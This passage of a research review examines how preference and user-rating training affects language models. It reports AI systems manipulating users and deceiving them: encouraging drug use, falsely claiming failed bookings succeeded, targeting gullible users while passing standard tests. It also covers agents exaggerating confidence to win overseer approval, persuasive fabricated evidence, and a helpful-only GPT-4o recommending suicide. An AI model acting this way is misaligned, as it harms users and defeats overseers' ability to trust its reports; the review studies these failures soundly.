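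In a model with 3 billion parameters, 23% of answers changed when the user stated an opinion. The new method cut this to 4% and raised accuracy under that pressure from 80% to 93%. But three of the other four models tested changed little on this measure. Fine-tuning on correct answers to questions with misleading opinions attached worked slightly better, with 1% of answers changing, and used about one eightieth of the computing power. The new method is therefore mainly useful when correct answers are scarce.

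Personal advice often has no correct answer to train on. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model identify other people whom the user's actions would affect and judge whether each would accept a response. A response that everyone accepts, including the user, becomes the preferred answer, and one that anyone vetoes becomes the rejected answer. The researchers train the model on these pairs with a variant of DPO.

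| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Sides with a user whom other people judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both sides when each describes the same conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |

A model could improve on all three tests just by criticizing everyone. But on general advice questions, the aim was to endorse users as often as human advisers do, and the average gap between the models and people fell from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that the models still followed instructions well. Their method changes what counts as a better answer, so pleasing the user is no longer enough. However, the model makes all the judgements itself, and it still sided with about a third of the users whom others considered wrong.

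## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' ratings of answers. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, but neither establishes which change caused the sycophancy. A controlled experiment from 2024 shows more clearly what training on user ratings can do.

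### The release and the rollback

According to OpenAI's more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a quick partial fix, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

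The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

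### How a new reward can weaken an old one

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each rating covers a single answer and comes from the person who asked for it, whereas paid workers compare pairs of answers.

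OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, as other preference data does. A weighted sum of two rewards shows how this could happen:

$$r=(1-w)\,r_{\text{main}}+w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

OpenAI has not published the weights it gave the rewards, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a user states a false belief. The main reward is 1 point higher for a correction than for an agreeing answer, while the users' reward is 3 points higher for the agreeing answer. If the users' reward has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the agreeing answer's total score exceeds the correction's by $4w-1$ points. The correction therefore scores higher when $w$ is below 0.25, and the agreeing answer scores higher when $w$ is above it.

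If a starting model agrees 30% of the time and is optimized with $\tau=0.1$, the optimal model agrees only 5% of the time with $w=0.2$, but 76% of the time with $w=0.3$. The main reward favours the correction equally in both cases, but at $w=0.3$ the users' reward outweighs it. A signal's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary, so a developer can't judge that influence from the weight alone.

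Several small changes can together have the same effect. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Suppose agreement starts 1 point behind and each of three changes raises it by 0.4. After any two of them, it is still 0.2 points behind, and the optimal model agrees 5% of the time. After all three, it is 0.2 points ahead and the model agrees 76% of the time, even though a developer who tested each change separately would have seen no problem.

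### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to test the model's mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on users trying to cause harm, but also covered sensitive subjects such as suicide and health.

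The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, people seemed to like the update. This was weak evidence that the model was safe, because the test measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged, and a model could win that approval through flattery.

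Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy in their hands-on testing. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The blogger Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

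Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with deception or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try certain updates early. In its first account, it had said it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. OpenAI did not say in either account whether it would keep the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

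### What the incident proves

Restoring the previous version brought back more balanced answers, so something in the update had made the model more sycophantic. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would need to train the update again without it and compare the two models. A third model, with the thumbs reward as the only change, would show whether that reward was enough by itself to make the model sycophantic. OpenAI's two accounts include neither experiment and no measurement of how sycophantic the withdrawn model was. It is also unclear how much of the user feedback was new, because OpenAI said in the first account that it already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, but in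 the second it described an additional reward introduced by the update.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* goes further and calls the incident reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited the feedback to win superficial approval. This explanation is plausible, but the published evidence is not strong enough to confirm it.

The update's training included other rewards for accuracy and safety, so the incident did not test training on helpfulness alone. User approval is only a proxy for helpfulness, since people may like advice that later hurts them or fail to notice an error.

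The case also does not clearly show that training eroded honest behaviour. OpenAI says it usually starts from a base model, then applies supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If it built the April update this way, the new training taught the model less restraint than the previous version had learned, rather than removing restraint it already had.

### Training on simulated user ratings

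Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on user ratings without the other changes that complicate the ChatGPT case. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a safety-trained model that behaved well in almost all their tests. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model rated its answers as those users might, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They stopped when the ratings no longer improved.

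They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from individual answers marked good or bad. It suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it does not need two answers to the same prompt.

| Situation | What led to good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes an urge, such as taking drugs or stealing | Support for the urge | To encourage it, and even advise on how to act on it |
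| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from booking |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | The user choosing the harmful option and enjoying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

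The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The starting model had already had safety training, so this is direct evidence that training on approval can remove safe behaviour as well as fail to teach it. The researchers found similar changes in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded harm. That is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems, where many people would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions in which only some users were "gameable", meaning a harmful answer could win their approval. The descriptions of gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent.

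Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the rest appropriately. This strategy earns the highest ratings, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%. The model learned to target gameable users even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, by using other differences between users.

Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that gives harmful answers to all of them and to nobody else has an average harmful-answer rate of only 2%. Williams and colleagues ran the sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues and a standard toxicity test on their trained models. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users, and models trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the starting model. Good offline results are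 therefore weak evidence that training on user ratings has done no harm.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. The model almost always justified harmful advice by claiming it was good for the user, although its training had included no written reasoning.

### Adding safety data and filtering conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by adding two safety datasets to the training data, including Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons. They split each comparison into a good example and a bad one. Adding safety data did little to reduce the behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer could wrongly conclude that it had worked.

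Part of the reason may be that the safety data covered other kinds of conversation, so the model could learn to answer those safely and still learn that encouragement pleased the simulated users. Data quality may also have mattered. Many of the preferred harmlessness responses that Chehbouni and colleagues audited were themselves harmful, and splitting a pair turns such a response into an example of good behaviour. The researchers did not test either explanation.

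They had more success using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed.

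These experiments show what a model can learn from user ratings, but not how often it would learn the same things from real users. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward particular kinds of harm, and they describe the setup for advice on risky choices as unrealistic. User ratings were also the only reward in the experiments, whereas OpenAI combined them with other rewards. A second reward can penalize a harmful answer that the user likes, which safety examples from unrelated conversations cannot do. So although the safety data failed, the experiments do not show that a strong enough main reward would fail too.

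### Sycophancy in OpenAI's later system cards

A system card is the report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported that the company had begun scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a training reward. This adds a signal to the weighted sum that directly discourages agreement.

The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of conversations, where lower scores are better. The faster GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the GPT-5 reasoning model scored 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, the faster GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

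This is good evidence of improvement, although OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not the withdrawn version. If the tests used the same grader as the training, the gain could partly reflect learning to score well with that grader. OpenAI did not report how often the models wrongly contradicted users, so the scores alone can't rule out an overcorrection.

OpenAI soon added a related measure, emotional reliance, which concerns unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (October 2025) describes an update that reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

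OpenAI's 2026 system cards still report emotional reliance but contain little about sycophancy. The safety, health and hallucination sections of the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) give no sycophancy score, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy. In that card's difficult simulated conversations, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses complied with the policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced, a difference OpenAI did not consider statistically significant. This measure cannot replace a sycophancy score, because a model can endorse a false belief without making anyone dependent on it.

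Some tests in the July card for GPT-5.6 involve users' opinions, such as a patient's own diagnosis or a suggested answer to a moral question. But OpenAI reported how well a monitor could detect the user's influence in the model's written reasoning, not how often users changed the model's answer. On one set of moral questions, the influence was harder to detect in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 because the newer model acknowledged it less often.

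OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no sycophancy score in its sections on safety, health, hallucinations or alignment. It does report on deception, including a test similar to the failed bookings in the 2024 experiment. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol did not disclose this in its final answer 77.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large gain in honesty about the model's own work, but the test does not measure whether the model will correct a user who is wrong.

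## Overconfidence and persuasive errors after preference training

A wrong answer does less damage when the model signals uncertainty. Preference training can weaken that signal by raising a model's confidence faster than its accuracy. It may also make a model's arguments for wrong answers more convincing, though the main evidence for this comes from one disputed study.

The probability a model assigns to an answer need not agree with the confidence it states in words.

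A reward model is well calibrated when its scores accurately predict how often people will choose one answer over another. Anthropic's helpfulness-only reward model from 2022 was well calibrated in this sense, but this kind of calibration doesn't measure whether answers are true. If workers choose a fluent false answer 73% of the time, a perfectly calibrated reward model will predict that rate and score the false answer higher.

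### The probabilities a model assigns to answers

The best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model assigned to each option with how often options given that probability were correct. The two matched closely in the base model but much less well after post-training, which included RLHF.

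GPT-4 had not become less knowledgeable. The base and final models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and the final model did much better on TruthfulQA, although OpenAI did not check whether the training data contained TruthfulQA questions. The training also included safety prompts and rule-based rewards, so the plots don't isolate the effect of helpfulness data.

The training objective gives reason to expect some loss of calibration after preference training. A base model is trained with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This penalty is a proper loss, meaning that on average it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. If answer A is right for 80% of questions of a certain kind, the model does best by giving A a probability of 80%.

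RLHF contains no such incentive. Suppose the reward model scores A one point higher than B on all these questions. With $\tau=1$, the optimal model gives A a probability of 92%, and with $\tau=0.1$ more than 99.99%, although A is still right only 80% of the time. This is not necessarily dishonest, since a careful person who had to choose one answer would also choose A every time. The model might still answer "about 80%" if asked how sure it was.

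*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) provides evidence about which training stage harms calibration. It compares three models from the Zephyr family: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It measures calibration after grouping answers by meaning, so different wordings of the same answer count together. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning also minimizes a proper loss and DPO does not. The result differs from the pattern for truthfulness in the small models that Li and colleagues trained, where imitation caused most of the decline.

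Zephyr's preference data included honesty scores that rewarded appropriate caution in the text of an answer, but these scores evidently did not keep the model's probabilities calibrated.

### Reward models prefer high stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked two pairs of models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The models trained only with supervised fine-tuning gave a range of ratings, while their counterparts trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones.

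To find out why, the researchers took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added a line to each answer stating a random confidence rating, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred an answer with a high rating to the same answer with a low one, even if it was the worse answer of its pair. When the better answer had the low rating and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the ratings.

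This test used explicit numerical confidence ratings, so it doesn't directly show how reward models score confident prose. Preference datasets rarely contain such ratings, so the reward models had probably learned to score confident answers higher in general, and this carried over to the ratings.

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B in several ways. The table shows its ECE when it answered without written reasoning.

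| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| Science | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Common sense | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

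In Leng and colleagues' results, ordinary PPO mostly improved Llama 3's calibration, although they write that it made calibration worse. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell on four of the six tests, and on five of six when the model reasoned step by step. On Mistral 7B, ordinary PPO raised ECE on five of the six tests without written reasoning, but by less than 0.02 each time.

Rising accuracy probably explains the falls in ECE. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 41% to 47%, which implies that its average confidence rose from 87% to 89%. The same calculation implies that PPO made the model more confident on all six tests, but on most of them its accuracy rose by more.

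The third column of results gives better evidence that the reward model's bias matters. Ordinary PPO training included no requests for confidence ratings, so the bias could affect ratings only indirectly. When the researchers added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model, ECE ended up above its starting value on five of the six tests. The ratings also became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher rating than a random wrong one (counting ties as half), fell to between 0.50 and 0.53, where 0.50 is pure chance.

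### How the two corrections work

The first correction, PPO-M, changes the reward model. The researchers made four versions of each training pair, with a high and a low rating on both the better answer $y_w$ and the worse answer $y_l$. They then fine-tuned the reward model $r$ to minimize

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,\text{high})-r(y_w,\text{low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_l,\text{low})-r(y_l,\text{high})\big)$$

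The first term teaches it to prefer high confidence on the better answer, and the second to prefer low confidence on the worse one.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training. The researchers remove the rating, score the bare answer and compare this score, $\hat r$, with a running average of recent scores, $\bar r$. With the rating rescaled to a number $s$ between 0 and 1, the final reward is

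$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

High confidence raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one. If the average score is 2, for example, an answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 3.8 with a confidence of 0.9 but only 2.2 with a confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.8 with a confidence of 0.1.

Neither method specifically rewards the confidence rating that would make the model calibrated. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of scoring one point above average and a 30% chance of scoring one point below. The expected adjustment under PPO-C is then $0.8(s-0.5)$, which is highest when the model claims complete certainty. PPO-M teaches the reward model only whether a high confidence rating should score above a low one. Both methods also treat the better-scoring answer as the one that deserves confidence, so they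 can reward confidence in a false answer that scores well.

Even so, both corrections lowered ECE on every test in the table. Much of the gain seems to come from lower confidence overall, since AUC often did not improve. On the science questions, AUC was 0.65 after ordinary PPO, 0.61 with PPO-M and 0.59 with PPO-C.

The corrected models lost little helpfulness. On MT-Bench, Llama 3 scored 7.34 before PPO, 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, ordinary PPO gained 4.6 points, and the corrected models lost about one point or less of that gain. A version of PPO-M for DPO also reduced ECE without lowering accuracy. These results suggest that much of the overconfidence is not necessary for helpfulness.

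### Rewarding sycophancy had little effect on calibration

Rewarding a model for agreeing with false claims might damage its calibration, as rewarding confidence can. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. The model gained 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and gained 0.2 for hedging. It could earn up to 0.5 more for using words that express certainty.

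On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE rose only slightly, from 0.097 to 0.103, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The "collapse" in the title did not occur, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect because the 95% interval for each ECE was about 0.05 wide.

The training was also brief, at 750 steps, and the model resisted it. Before training, it corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts. The MMLU questions contained no user opinion, so the test did not measure whether the model became overconfident when a user suggested a wrong answer. Sahoo calls the starting model a base model but attributes its resistance to instruction tuning, so earlier training may already have affected its calibration. Because the training rewarded sycophancy, the result is weak evidence about the effects of ordinary helpfulness data.

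### Repairing calibration afterwards

Developers can also correct a model's confidence after preference training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by one constant, which spreads the probabilities more evenly without changing which answer ranks highest. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), temperature scaling reduced a DPO model's ECE from 0.195 to 0.113. Fine-tuning with calibration as part of the objective instead reduced it to 0.024, and a variant that kept accuracy higher reached 0.090.

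That study also shows that ECE can be a misleading target. Training only to answer correctly gave 90% accuracy but poor calibration. Training only to minimize ECE brought ECE near zero, but accuracy fell to 25% because the model had moved towards random guessing.

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes one that uses the original pre-trained model to correct the post-trained model's confidence. The paper warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

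Some newer models are also overconfident. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports the stated confidence of two small OpenAI models on subjective labelling tasks. When GPT-5-mini rated the sense of control expressed in short texts, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.624. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to accuracy, cut this to 0.005 using 1,000 labelled examples. Temperature scaling cut it only to 0.351, probably because it cannot lower a confidence below 50% and the model seems to have been right far less often than that. These figures do not show whether preference training caused the overconfidence, because they include no version of either model from before that training.

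Platt scaling cut GPT-5-mini's expected calibration error from 0.329 to 0.031 on a task about humour. But the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, was still 0.235, close to the 0.25 that always answering "50%" would score. The corrected confidence matched accuracy well on average but barely helped distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

### Does a calibration reward aim at the impossible?

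A developer who knows the correct answers can reward calibration directly, for example by subtracting the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome from the reward. Unlike PPO-C, this method rewards the model for stating its exact chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the model earns the highest average reward by saying 70%.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, argue that RLHF with such a term "targets an infeasible point". They consider an agent that chooses an action, states its confidence $r$ and may act alone if an overseer approves. Its reward is

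$$V(r)=-w_C(r-p)^2+w_A\,q(r)\,R$$

Here $p$ is the true chance of success, $q(r)$ is the chance of approval at confidence $r$, and $R$ is the value of the task. The weights $w_C$ and $w_A$ set how much calibration and acting alone matter. The first term is highest at $r=p$, but the second is higher at confidence levels more likely to win approval.

Suppose that the overseer approves any confidence of at least $t$, and that $p$ is below $t$. An honest agent earns 0. One that raises its report to exactly $t$ earns $w_AR-w_C(t-p)^2$, so exaggeration pays whenever

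$$w_AR>w_C(t-p)^2$$

With $p=0.6$, $t=0.8$ and $R=1$, exaggeration pays as soon as $w_A$ exceeds 4% of $w_C$.

The theorem is that no agent can always choose the most useful action, always state its true chance of success and always win approval, if that chance is sometimes below the approval threshold. In those cases, an honest report does not win approval. An agent can achieve any two of the three goals under a fixed threshold, provided that a safer action is available when it gives up usefulness. For instance, it can always be useful and honest if it accepts that the overseer will sometimes withhold approval.

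The "infeasible point" therefore includes complete autonomy, which a developer may not want anyway. The theorem doesn't show that a calibration reward is useless or makes an assistant less honest. Lovén and colleagues describe the result as a tradeoff and say that ordinary RLHF and DPO avoid it because they don't try to reward calibration. They attribute the overconfidence of models trained with those methods to flawed rewards, which better reward models and data could fix.

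The assumptions hold better for some systems than for others:

- **Some tasks are too hard.** The agent's best action must sometimes fall short of the threshold. This is realistic for any demanding threshold.
- **Approval depends on stated confidence.** This fits an agent that needs permission to act, but a chatbot answering questions often faces no such check. Lovén and colleagues extend the argument to RLHF by treating the reward model's preference for confidence as an implicit check. The experiments by Leng and colleagues support this for ordinary reward models, but their retrained reward model preferred low confidence on worse answers.
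- **The agent knows its exact chance of success.** Current models do not, and the low AUC scores suggest that their stated confidence is a poor guide. Lovén and colleagues regard this assumption as a simplified way to describe the incentives in training.
- **Calibration must hold on every task.** ECE asks for much less. Suppose that an agent has a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and 75% on the rest, and that the threshold is 80%. If it always says 85%, its ECE is zero and it always wins approval. The theorem therefore does not rule out an ECE of zero, although such reports would not help the overseer distinguish the tasks.

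The tradeoff can also be small. In the example, the agent gains nothing by exaggerating if $w_A$ is below 4% of $w_C$. A second model rewarded only for accurate confidence could report confidence on the agent's behalf. Lovén and colleagues add that a strong KL penalty can limit the loss of calibration if the starting model is well calibrated and stays fixed as the reference.

Lovén and colleagues tested the theory by selecting among up to 32 answers from Qwen 2.5 7B on 100 tasks, using the correct answers to calculate the calibration term. When no bonus for passing the threshold competed with that term, selection cut the Brier score by 50%. At the largest bonus, the score was 41% higher than with no bonus. The same pattern appeared in two other model families. They leave open whether training with PPO or DPO, rather than selecting among answers, would also produce it.

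### Wrong answers that people accept as right

Calibrated confidence would help users only if they noticed it, and a persuasive argument can mislead them without any stated confidence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing.

In one task, a version of Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. The researchers trained both models with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the coding task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, a rule meant to imitate how people check code.

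Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Both groups judged outputs from before and after PPO on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them.

| Task and reward | Change in outputs judged correct | Wrong outputs accepted before PPO | Wrong outputs accepted after PPO |
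|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Real accuracy barely improved in any of the three experiments. The last two columns cover only questions that both models got wrong, so the increases do not come from the models failing different questions. The evaluators had not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

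After training, the reading model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In one case it used fabricated economic statistics to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed evaluators' simple tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full test set. The program written by the model before training passed 58.3%, but evaluators could more easily see that it was wrong.

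As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy then improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed rewards were the cause. The programming result is less surprising, though, because the model was rewarded for programs that passed two easy tests, even if they failed harder ones.

The experiments may also have had more basic faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge that their own evidence is not comprehensive, but doubt that the study provides much evidence about standard RLHF, which uses ratings from paid annotators rather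 than users. Carroll also co-wrote the 2024 study in which models learned to manipulate simulated users for good ratings, so the dispute is about this experiment, not whether feedback can ever teach deception.

The evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but it is still unclear whether ordinary preference training produces such models. Finding out would require repeating all three experiments, including the human evaluations, with corrected code.

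## OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o and the spread to unrelated values

Preference labels can directly reward agreement or a confident tone, but training can also change behaviour that the training data don't cover. OpenAI found signs of this in a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, and a smaller study found that helpfulness training weakened a model's concern for animals. Neither result shows the effect of training on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, and some other experiments suggest the opposite effect.

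Laboratories keep helpful-only models because safety-trained ones often refuse the questions that test for dangerous abilities, as *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* explains.

### Harmful answers to harmless questions

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. They measured it by giving each model 44 prompts. In some, a user was bored or had a hangover. Others asked for quick ways to make money, or what the model would do as ruler of the world.

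GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 for malice, and the misalignment score is the share of answers graded 4 or 5. Those answers showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The researchers replaced refusals, nonsense, off-topic answers and obvious jokes with new samples, so refusals could not lower a model's score.

The helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% before any further fine-tuning. In about half of the misaligned answers, it recommended suicide, with instructions, to a user who had asked a harmless question about a personal problem. Most of the others were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. OpenAI had been using the model for internal tests and had not known about this behaviour.

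The average is low because the problem was concentrated in a few areas. A model that always failed three of the 44 prompts and never failed the others would also average 7%.

OpenAI had trained the model to comply with requests for cruel insults and for instructions for self-harm and other dangerous activities. Unexpectedly, the model also gave such answers to people who had not asked for them. Wang and colleagues think this behavior probably generalized from the helpful-only training. It differs from harmful compliance because the answers didn't help with what the user wanted.

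### Harmless data that made the model worse

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the helpful-only model on other data. Correct advice written by a language model lowered the misalignment score or left it about the same. But harmless data written by people, including math solutions and code, tended to raise it, as did synthetic examples of cheating on programming tests. The highest score was about 21%, three times the starting level.

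Most of the misaligned answers were of kinds the model had given before, so the new data seem to have amplified an existing fault rather than created a new one. Wang and colleagues suggest a link with the loss of safety that Qi and colleagues found after fine-tuning on harmless data, but they did not investigate the cause or check whether other helpful-only models react the same way.

The safety-trained GPT-4o was more robust to this data than the helpful-only model, which gave misaligned answers even while it remained coherent. After fine-tuning on human-written answers, the safety-trained model became misaligned only when it also became incoherent. When the researchers excluded versions that wrote too much nonsense, its misalignment score stayed below 1% for every human-written dataset.

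Part of the problem may be that human writing differs from the model's own style. When GPT-4o made small, often barely noticeable changes to the human answers, models trained on the revised answers were less incoherent and less misaligned than those trained on the originals.

Safety training gave no such protection against deliberately bad data. Both versions of GPT-4o became broadly misaligned, to a similar degree, after supervised fine-tuning on wrong advice about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance.

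### A reasoning model without safety training

The two versions did differ when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, and a helpful-only version of it. Both scored 0% on the misalignment test before the reinforcement learning, so helpful-only training does not always produce the behaviour found in GPT-4o. However, the helpful-only o3-mini still refused some requests and may have been less thoroughly helpful-only than the GPT-4o version.

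The researchers then rewarded both models for insecure code or for inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. The helpful-only model became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. When asked for quick ways to make money before this training, the helpful-only model suggested ideas such as freelance work and selling unwanted belongings. After learning to write insecure code, it suggested theft, phishing and ransomware.

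Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. In supervised fine-tuning, both versions imitate the same answers. However, o3-mini never learned to give the inaccurate health advice that the researchers were rewarding, so its lack of misalignment in that run is not evidence that safety training protected it.

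This experiment also concerns vulnerability to bad rewards, since the helpful-only training alone had left the score at 0%.

OpenAI has only briefly described how it made the two helpful-only models and has not published the data or training details. GPT-4o was rewarded for answering every request, including harmful ones, whereas Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons came mostly from ordinary requests. The 7% score therefore cannot be attributed to helpfulness preferences in general, because rewarding compliance with requests for self-harm instructions could have caused it even if ordinary comparisons would not.

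### Compassion for animals

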